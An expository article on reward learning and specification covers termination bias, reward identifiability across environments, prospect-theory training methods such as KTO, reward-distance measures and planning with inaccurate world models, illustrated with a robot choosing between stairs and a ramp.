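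In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the arm failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. With the paper's own method, which learns a reward for the absorbing state from whether the expert's demonstrations reach it, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

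Even when rewards can be positive or negative, the learner may still favour ending a task early. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative. The learner then often ends the task to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this tendency termination bias when the rewards are purely negative. It also points out that the learned absorbing reward is limited because a task may end in several ways, only some of which count as success.

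### Trainers who mostly give praise

Human trainers can cause the same problem. Knox and Stone found that when people watched an agent act and gave it positive or negative rewards, the rewards were positive on the whole. In tasks with a goal, an agent that gave enough weight to later rewards could therefore collect more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) lists this "positive circuits problem" among the biggest difficulties in learning from human feedback.

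Knox and Stone proposed a low discount factor as one remedy. If the trainer gives +1 a step, the extra reward for finishing has to exceed 9 at γ = 0.9 to make finishing worthwhile, but only 1 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward and loses nothing by finishing. The other remedy is to make the task continue, for example by returning the agent to the start whenever it reaches the goal, so that finishing no longer ends the trainer's rewards.

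Ignoring later rewards would be safe if trainers scored each action by its optimal advantage. The agent would then never gain reward by circling, because no action scores above 0 and at least one step in the circle leads away from the goal. A trainer who praises every correct step gives positive scores instead. The trainer probably means that the agent is doing well so far, but the agent treats the praise as a reason to keep going.

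### Why clips of equal length leave the constant open

A reward model learned from comparisons can be off by a constant at every step even if it predicts every choice correctly. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the total rewards of two clips of behaviour. If both clips have n steps, adding k to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount (nk without discounting), so the difference doesn't change.

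In the looping example, a reward of +1 per step makes the agent loop, and a reward of −1 per step makes it finish. Under either reward, we would expect people to be evenly split between any two clips of the same length, so we could not learn which reward is right by collecting more such comparisons.

Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. If one clip has five steps and the other three, adding k to every step changes the difference between their total rewards by 2k. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step, if people choose exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula and the data are unlimited. Their fragments can have any length, including zero. An empty fragment has a total reward of 0, so a person would prefer a single step worth r to nothing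 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r)), which determines r. But it is hard to say what a person would mean by preferring one second of walking to no clip at all. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limiting fragment length to future work.

Designers can also keep the clips equally long and let them run past the end of the task. If people compared ten steps of looping with three steps of work followed by seven of standing idle at the goal, their choices would show how they value looping relative to having finished. A constant added to every step, including the idle ones, would still cancel out, but it would be harmless.

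The problem doesn't arise when a reward model scores each of a chatbot's complete answers once, because adding a constant raises every score by the same amount. But some developers collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer instead of comparisons, which requires people to decide what counts as good enough.

### Reference points and loss aversion

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on choices between gambles, describes how people evaluate outcomes relative to a reference point z₀. An outcome z has the value

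v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at or above z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

In their 1992 study, the median participant had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. An α below 1 means each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means a loss matters more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. The full theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities.

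The choice of reference point can reverse a decision even when the outcomes stay the same. Suppose the robot falls on the stairs with probability 0.15. The stairs then have an expected cost of 2.5, compared with 3 for the ramp, so they are the better route. A person who treats the ramp's cost as normal sees a safe climb as a gain of 2 and a fall as a loss of 8. Using the median figures and undistorted probabilities, this person values the stairs at about −0.54 and the ramp at 0, and so picks the ramp. A person who expects a safe climb, at a cost of 1, sees the ramp as a certain loss of 2. This person values the stairs at about −2.56 and the ramp at about −4.14, and so picks the stairs. The first person would switch to the ramp once the chance of a fall passed about 0.12, the second at about 0.24, and someone minimizing expected cost at 0.2.

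So a program that assumes people minimise expected cost would infer different costs from these two people, although they face the same ones.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this value function to train language models on answers that people have marked as good or bad. They compared their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. Both methods give an answer y to a prompt x an implied reward based on how much training has changed its probability:

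r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the one training starts from. If an answer is twice as probable under π as under π_ref, its reward is 0.69.

In KTO, a good answer with implied reward r has the value λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) and a bad one λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)), and training maximises the average value. The logistic function σ replaces the powers in Kahneman and Tversky's formula because those powers made training numerically unstable. The parameter β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad answers. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the answers that the model itself would write. If a crude change to the model raises this average as much as it raises the reward of a good answer, the answer gains no value. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO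 estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts, and replaces any negative estimate with 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that comparisons don't determine these values. Adding to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the best policy nor any Bradley–Terry probability, but it does change the values if the reference point stays fixed. KTO calculates its reference point, z₀, from the model's own probabilities rather than learning it from people, and a person giving a thumbs-down may have had a different standard in mind.

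In their tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, KTO beat DPO on Llama models of 7 and 30 billion parameters when both were used without a round of ordinary fine-tuning first. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia family of models. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 per cent and one trained with DPO scored 40 per cent. On tests of general knowledge and programming, the two were within a point of each other. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good answers and gave the remaining ones more weight.

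The experiments support having a reference point more than they support loss aversion. Removing z₀ lowered the mathematics score to 49.5 and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 49. But KTO weights good and bad answers equally by default, so its standard form has no loss aversion. Doubling the relative weight of bad answers, which comes close to the human figure of 2.25, cut the reasoning score to 30.5 but slightly improved programming. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, and suggest giving bad ones more weight only where avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic text. They also say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles.

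#### Later work on the zero point

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) explain learning from thumbs up and down without prospect theory. They train the model as a classifier that should give good answers a positive implied reward and bad answers a negative one. They prove that the classifier's loss is always higher than DPO's, so lowering it also limits DPO's loss. The gap between the two losses depends on the zero point. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 3 and a bad one has 1. DPO uses only the difference of 2, and its loss is 0.13. The classifier's loss is 1.36, mostly because the bad answer's reward is positive. Moving the zero point to 2, halfway between the two rewards, lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63 and leaves DPO's unchanged.

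In practice, Jung and colleagues put the zero halfway between the average rewards of good and bad answers. This improved the classifier on both datasets and both models they tested, and the classifier then did better than DPO in two of the four combinations. KTO did less well in their tests than in the paper that introduced it. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, it improved on the starting model by only about half as much as DPO did. The best zero point for training may therefore have little to do with the one people use when they judge an answer.

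In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They start from the finding that DPO and KTO work better when the model keeps generating new answers for people or a reward model to judge than when it learns from a fixed dataset. In their instruction-following tests, training on new answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. They closed this gap with two changes to training on fixed data. The first regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which resets every implied reward to zero. The second limits how far each word's probability can move before that word stops affecting training.

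They derive the second change from how people misjudge probabilities, assuming that people misjudge a language model's outputs the same way they misjudge monetary gambles. They didn't test this assumption on people, so the better win rates show that the training method works but don't show that it matches human perception. The method also needs suitable data, and they don't claim that it closes the gap on every fixed dataset.

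## Objectives that agree only in one environment

An engineer who stores only the average cost of each route assigns the stairs a cost of 2, whether or not the robot falls. This is the correct expected cost in dry weather. In rain, the true expected cost of the stairs rises to 6, but the robot still prefers them to the ramp, which costs 3.

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number or adding a potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged under any dynamics, whereas the flat charge is correct only under the dry-weather dynamics.

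### Moving cost between outcomes

The flat charge is an example of successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution after their symbol for the next state. A reward r₂ is a successor redistribution of r₁ under dynamics p if the two have the same expectation for every state and action:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) r₂(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) r₁(s, a, s′)

The reward for one outcome can rise as long as the reward for another falls enough to compensate. Rewards for transitions that never happen under p can change freely, because they have no weight in the sum.

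Each row of the table gives stair costs that average 2 in dry weather. The first row has the true costs and the second has the flat charge.

| Safe climb | Fall | Average when dry | Average in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | −7 | 2 | −2 |

In dry weather, each policy has the same expected cost under all four rows. In rain, the best route is the ramp under the first and third rows and the stairs under the other two. The last row rewards the robot for falling, but its choices in dry weather would not reveal this.

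### Why potential shaping survives the rain

Potential shaping can also use the value calculated for dry weather. This subtracts 2 from every cost, leaving −1 for a safe climb, 9 for a fall and 1 for the ramp. In rain, the stairs still cost 3 more than the ramp on average, so the robot correctly takes the ramp.

The dry-weather advantages, written as costs, are 0 for the stairs and 1 for the ramp, so a robot that minimises them takes the stairs in any weather. They differ from the shaped costs only in replacing −1 and 9 with their dry-weather average of 0. The information about falls was lost in this averaging, not in the subtraction.

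An optimality-preserving transformation can change the reward in any way that leaves the same actions optimal under the given dynamics. Formally, some function Ψ of the state must satisfy

Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under r₁. Ψ is then the optimal value function of the new reward. Raising the ramp's cost from 3 to 7 is such a change in dry weather, when the stairs cost 2. In rain it sends the robot up the stairs, because 6 is less than 7, even though the cost of a fall is exactly right.

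| Change | Depends on the dynamics | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | No | Advantages, in every environment |
| Successor redistribution | Yes | Q-values, in one environment |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Yes | The optimal actions, in one environment |

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment, including the bad ones, exactly when potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turn one reward into the other. Raising the ramp's cost to 7 meets this condition because the robot has only one decision to make. In a task with several decisions, changing the gaps between actions can change which of two imperfect policies is better.

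### What values and behaviour reveal about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much unlimited demonstrations could reveal about the reward to a learner that knows the dynamics.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns Q-values. Anyone who knows Q for some policy can rearrange the Bellman equation to find the expected reward of each action:

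Σ p(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The right-hand side contains only known quantities, since V is an average of Q. It gives one number for each action, even when the action has several possible outcomes. Q-values therefore determine the reward only up to successor redistribution. For example, the stairs have a Q-value of −2 in dry weather under every row of the first table.

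By Theorem 3.2, an optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the optimal actions determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. If the policy might leave out some optimal actions, it determines even less about the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

People who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about their reward than people who never do. A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*), where A* is the action's optimal advantage and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. By Theorem 3.3, such a policy determines the reward up to successor redistribution and potential shaping if β is known. The same is true of the policies in control as inference that maximise return plus entropy. For example, someone with β = 1 who takes the dry stairs 73 times in 100 must think the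 stairs are better than the ramp by about 1, while someone who always takes the stairs reveals only that they think the stairs are better. Neither person reveals how the cost of the stairs divides between safe climbs and falls.

This ambiguity is harmless if the robot will only work in dry weather, because every reward that fits the data then leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

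### When the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 describes how badly such a reward can fail in another environment. The theorem applies to any reward r₁, any two sets of dynamics, and any table that assigns a number to each state and action. It states that some successor redistribution of r₁ under the first dynamics has expected rewards under the second that match the table wherever the two dynamics differ.

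The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action. For the stairs, let x be the cost of a safe climb, y the cost of a fall and L the average cost we want in rain:

0.9x + 0.1y = 2

0.5x + 0.5y = L

The solution is x = 2.5 − 0.25L and y = 2.25L − 2.5. Choosing L = 6 gives the true costs of 1 and 11, and choosing L = 100 gives −22.5 and 222.5. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The result also applies to anything calculated from the training Q-values, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies, so no amount of such data can guarantee good behaviour after the change.

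The theorem allows rewards of any size, which matters when the environment changes only slightly. If D is the extra cost of a fall over a safe climb, and the dry-weather average is 2, the average at a fall probability of p is 2 + (p − 0.1)D. If the probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, the stairs can cost 6 on average only if D is 400, with a cost of −38 for a safe climb and 362 for a fall. If we knew that D was between 0 and 20, the average would lie between 2 and 2.2. In real rain, at p = 0.5, the same limits on D would allow an average anywhere from 2 to 10.

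Skalse and Abate expect similar dynamics to lead to similar policy rankings, but leave the analysis to later work. The arithmetic supports this expectation only if the rewards are bounded.

A theorem about what could happen doesn't show what a particular learning algorithm will do. Many algorithms penalise large numbers. One that picks the costs with the smallest sum of squares, out of all the pairs that average 2 in dry weather, would choose about 2.20 for a safe climb and 0.24 for a fall. The fall gets the lower cost only because falls are rare in the data. With these costs, the stairs have an average cost of 1.22 in rain.

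A learner can make a similar mistake even when the weather stays the same, if it interprets the demonstrations using the wrong dynamics. Suppose a person demonstrates in dry weather but the learner believes that the stairs are wet. It correctly infers that the stairs cost 2 on average, and it knows that a safe climb costs 1. Because it assumes a fall probability of 0.5, it concludes that a fall costs 3 instead of 11. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee the right optimal policies when the learner has the wrong dynamics, and that a wrong discount factor causes the same problem in nearly all environments. They find the second result more surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

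### Rewards that ignore the next state

Theorem 4.2 requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be shifted between possible next states, so successor redistribution changes nothing. Q-values then determine the reward exactly.

But the robot's costs depend on whether it falls, so a designer who wants simpler rewards has to add states. Suppose the first objective assigns a cost of 1 to being on the stairs, 3 to being on the ramp and 10 to lying at the bottom after a fall, so a fall still costs 11 in total. A second objective assigns 2 to being on the stairs, 3 to being on the ramp and 0 to lying at the bottom. In dry weather, taking the stairs costs 2 on average under both objectives, but in rain it costs 6 under the first and 2 under the second.

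The second objective comes from the first by a combination of potential shaping and averaging. In terms of costs, the change is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ψ(s′) − ψ(s)

where ψ is 10 for the fallen state and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discount. Ordinary shaping would charge the extra 10 only when the robot actually fell. Here the robot instead pays 0.1 × 10 = 1 every time it uses the stairs, and that 1 stays the same in rain. Skalse and Abate show that such combinations remain possible for rewards on states and actions, even though successor redistribution alone is not.

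Simpler rewards therefore reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it. The expected rewards after a change cannot be completely arbitrary, because one potential for each state has to account for every difference. But as the robot example shows, a single potential can be enough to reverse a decision.

### Learning a reward for states alone

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the reward from the shaping. Their method, AIRL, is a form of adversarial imitation learning. It gives the discriminator a particular formula for the probability that a step came from the expert:

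D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the learner's policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. Once training succeeds, the learner behaves like the expert and D is one half everywhere. Then exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking the action, so f is the logarithm of that probability. If the expert maximises return plus entropy, that logarithm is the optimal advantage.

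Fu and colleagues call the advantage an "entangled" reward because it depends on the training environment. If the left corridor in the earlier example leads to the stairs and the right one to the ramp, the dry-weather advantages amount to a cost of 0 for going left and 1 for going right. If a builder swaps the corridors' destinations, a robot with these costs still goes left and ends up on the ramp.

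To prevent this, AIRL splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second function, h, can absorb any potential shaping, so g can be a reward that depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has a single outcome and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The robot's states fail this condition. The stairs can lead to the upper floor or to a fall, but no state can lead to both the stairs and a fall.

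They also state a more general theorem, in which linked states are enough even when outcomes depend on chance. A two-state environment in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) is a counterexample. Whatever the agent does, it goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 otherwise. The states are linked, but the agent's behaviour can't reveal whether it likes or dislikes state 1, because the agent can't influence where it goes. A reward of +1 for state 1 and a reward of −1 both fit the behaviour perfectly, but they would lead to opposite behaviour in an environment where the agent could choose its state.

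Fu and colleagues' experiments nevertheless show that restricting the reward to states can help. In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and stayed optimal when they changed the dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random after the change. In a maze where they moved a wall between training and testing, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. The other learned rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

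They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the altered robot learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs. Its average score was 130, less than half the 316 scored by a robot trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the expert scored −59 and did not move forwards, so the learned reward transferred much better than the policy.

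The restriction can also reduce performance even when the environment stays the same. On the Half-Cheetah running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one scored 1,840, slightly more than the expert. A designer also can't use a state-only reward to express a preference about actions, such as saving energy.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch the same person in more than one environment. Suppose someone takes the stairs about 73 times in 100 when they are dry and about 5 times in 100 in rain. At β = 1, these choices mean that the stairs are better by 1 in dry weather and worse by 3 in rain. With z as the cost of the ramp,

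z − (0.9x + 0.1y) = 1

z − (0.5x + 0.5y) = −3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4(y − x) = 4, so a fall costs 10 more than a safe climb. Substituting this back gives x = z − 2. The choices therefore determine all three costs up to a constant added to each.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version for rewards on states and actions. If two people maximise the same reward plus entropy, but face different dynamics or have different discount factors, their policies usually determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for checking this. The policy in each environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping under that environment's dynamics. If both environments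 have the same discount factor γ, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant when the only changes to the reward that both environments allow are constants. For n states, this means that the matrix [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] has rank 2n − 1, where P₀ and P₁ contain the transition probabilities and E matches each state–action pair to its state.

Rewards that depend on the next state take more environments to determine, because each new environment adds only one equation per action. The stairs have two possible outcomes, so the robot needs two kinds of weather. With ten possible outcomes, it would need at least ten kinds of weather.

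#### Environments that are almost the same

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of people's policies. Suppose we instead watch someone at fall probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, where they would take the stairs 73 and 69 per cent of the time respectively. If a small sample shows 73 per cent both times, we would conclude that a fall costs no more than a safe climb, when it costs 10 more. The same four-point error in the rain data, 9 per cent instead of 5, would change the estimate only from 10 to about 8.3.

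Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an extreme case by adding a second environment to the one where the agent has no influence. In the new environment, one action in one state slightly changes the transition probabilities. The two environments together satisfy the rank condition however slight the change is. But the reward with its sign reversed still fits the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly, so a learner with limited data could easily choose it. In a third environment, the agent can decide whether to stay in state 1. It would leave about 34 per cent of the time with the true reward and about 64 per cent with the reversed one.

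"Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes measuring how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of reward changes that don't affect behaviour. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly explains the behaviour in both environments will work nearly as well under any dynamics. The paper also gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single environment transfers to similar ones.

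#### Choosing where to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

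The largest loss over the available environments then provably shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. The guarantee extends to new dynamics with an additional error, which comes from features of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce this error.

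One experiment used 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random environments and tested the result on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. All pairs of environments in the first set differed by a similar amount, while some pairs in the second were much more alike than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
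| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned by cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned with cycling, then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward learned by choosing from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With similar differences, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing between them added little. With mixed differences, choosing mattered more than using all ten. The first two rows show that a reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than directly copying the expert's actions, so a reward does not always transfer better than a policy.

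In another test, the learner could choose from 100 mazes. When it chose from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when cycling through mazes. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all equally good.

These results come from environments small enough for a computer to list every state. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert maximises return plus entropy with a known temperature. An extension allows for imperfect experts, but with a larger error.

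#### Filling the gap with an assumption

Sometimes demonstrations are available from only one environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of drivers on a closed test track whose behaviour must guide a car in city streets. Many rewards fit the demonstrations, and their method picks one by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. It then uses that reward with data about the new environment's dynamics.

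Hao and colleagues solve the equations for the reward and the equations for the new problem together. Estimating the reward first and then using it to solve the new problem would pass any error in the estimate directly into the solution. They prove that, with the joint method, small errors in the value estimates from the first environment have no first-order effect on the result, provided that the data cover the situations that matter in both environments.

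This improves the estimate of the chosen reward, but it can't show that the choice was right. One standard choice sets the average reward in each state to zero. The robot would then get zero reward for lying at the bottom of the stairs, since it has only one available action there. The preference for the stairs would become a higher reward for choosing them at the start, so the robot would take them even in rain. To avoid this, someone has to know in advance how bad a fall is.

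### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers often want to compare a learned reward with a known one without training a policy on each. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping or a positive scale factor lead to the same optimal behaviour, so subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading. Three distance measures address this problem in different ways.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two reward functions without using the dynamics. It first removes any potential shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over states and actions drawn from fixed distributions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the adjusted rewards match up to a positive scale factor and 1 when they are exact opposites.

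The random draws can include transitions that never happen, where a learned reward may be meaningless. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) reduces this problem by drawing the next states for its averages from a model of the dynamics. But like EPIC, it keeps a separate reward for each outcome of an action, so it doesn't treat successor redistribution as harmless.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions under given transition dynamics. For each reward, one version calculates the advantage of every action under a fixed policy, such as choosing at random. It then rescales the two sets of advantages to the same size and measures the distance between them, which is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies the same way under those dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) use STARC in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement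 Learning* to study how large errors are, whereas their earlier paper classified rewards only as equivalent or not.

If a safe climb, a fall and the ramp have equal weight in the sample, the correlation between the true costs and the flat charge of 2 is −0.33, and EPIC and DARD both give a distance of 0.81. The STARC distance is zero in dry weather because both objectives give the stairs an advantage of 0.5 over choosing at random. In rain, the true advantage of the stairs is −1.5 but the flat charge still gives +0.5, so the two objectives are exact opposites after rescaling.

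The STARC distance of zero is correct for dry weather, but it doesn't show that the objectives disagree in rain. EPIC's distance of 0.81 shows that the objectives differ, but not whether the difference will matter in a particular environment. If we know where the robot will work, we can calculate STARC with that environment's dynamics. If we know only a range of possible environments, we can repeat the calculation for each.

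## Planning with an inaccurate model

A robot with the correct cost for a fall can still take the wrong route if it misjudges the probability of falling. If it uses the dry-weather probability in rain, it takes the stairs expecting an average cost of 2, when the true average is 6. A robot that had the correct probability but assigned the stairs a fixed cost of 2 would make the same choice, so the route alone doesn't show whether the model or the objective is wrong.

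Some model errors are harmless. The stairs are the better route whenever the fall probability is below 0.2, so a planner that assumes 0.1 when the true probability is 0.19 underestimates their expected cost by 0.9 but still chooses correctly. If the true probability is 0.21, the planner chooses the wrong route, but its expected cost is only 0.1 higher than that of the better route.

### How far off a value can be

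The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when the model is wrong. It measures the model's error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the stairs in rain, this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Suppose that the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most ε in total variation for every state and action, and that the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R. No value can then exceed R/(1 − γ). For a fixed policy, let V be the true value and V̂ the value calculated from the model's probabilities p̂. The present reward is the same in both, so subtracting one Bellman equation from the other leaves

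V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ (p̂ − p) V̂(s′) + γ Σ p [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The sum containing p̂ − p is the effect of putting probability on the wrong next states. Moving a share ε of the probability can change the average of V̂ by at most ε times its range, which is εR/(1 − γ). The other sum is an average of the errors in later states, so it can't exceed Δ, the largest error in any state. Therefore

Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

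If the reward depends on the next state, the model's expected reward for the present step can also be off by up to εR, and the bound becomes εR/(1 − γ)². The robot's task has a single step, so γ is 0, and the possible costs of the stairs span a range of 10. The bound is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which equals the gap between 2 and 6.

The bound grows quickly as tasks get longer. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

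Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the standard proof is so loose. It lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, as if none were already in the wrong place, and after 100 steps it has counted the entire probability. They instead track how far the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so the error is at most

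R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The bound is about 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. It is reached when the agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 1 per cent chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward from then on. At γ = 0.99, the value under the model is about 50 instead of 100, because a small error that recurs at every step acts like a lower discount factor.

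These bounds apply to one policy at a time, but a planner compares many. The policy it chooses scores at least as well in the model as the truly best policy does. The chosen policy can therefore be worse than the best one by at most the sum of the model's errors about the two. In rain, the model's error is 0 for the ramp, which is the best choice, and 4 for the stairs, which the robot chooses. The robot loses 3, within the bound of 4.

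### When a model reverses a ranking

A planner needs a model that ranks policies correctly, even if the model gets their values wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it gives one policy a higher value than another when the true dynamics give it a lower one. The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small adjustments to the action probabilities of some policy. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value.

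The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. A model that doesn't rank every policy correctly must either reverse some pairs or treat some unequal policies as equal. The theorem shows that no useful model makes only the second kind of mistake. It doesn't show that the reversed policies include the best one, or that the reversal loses much reward. For the robot's single decision, every fall probability below 0.2 produces the same ranking, so a model with a fall probability of 0.15 in dry weather is inaccurate but not exploitable.

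The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious reversal. Let η be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, meaning that the true dynamics and the model never disagree about two policies by more than η each. With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition holds for every set of policies if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

½ [1 + η + √((1 − η)² + 4η/ε)]

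With ε = 0.01 and η = 1, this is 11 steps. To plan over 100 steps with the same tolerance, the designer must reduce ε to about 0.0001. In the worst case, then, planning about ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

A wrong reward under the true dynamics can cause any ranking reversal that a wrong model can, as the flat penalty for the stairs illustrates. The paper proves this in general and shows that the converse is false. If rewards depend only on the action and policies don't depend on the state, the dynamics don't affect the ranking, but a wrong reward can still reverse it.

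### Why planners find a model's mistakes

Even if a model is right on average, a planner that compares many plans will tend to choose one whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose that 100 plans all have a true cost of 3, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about −2.5, so the lowest estimated cost averages about 0.5. With 1,000 plans, the lowest estimate would average below 0.

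In this example the planner is overconfident, but this does no harm because all the plans are equally good. Overconfidence can lead to a worse choice when the model is less accurate about worse plans. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a familiar plan costs 3, while every unfamiliar plan truly costs 4 and its predicted cost has the same random error as before. Searching more plans then makes the result worse. With one unfamiliar plan to consider, the planner wrongly picks it about 16 per cent of the time. With 100, it almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, with a predicted cost of about 1.5 and a true cost of 4.

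Researchers call this model exploitation, although it involves no intent. The planner only sorts plans by estimated cost, which favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term became standard after 2018, and earlier researchers wrote of "model bias" and "compounding error".

### Better predictions, worse control

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that if the simulation lemma can't be tightened, a designer might train the model differently. Developers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then give it to a planner that maximises reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that these are separate objectives, and that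 improving predictions needn't improve control.

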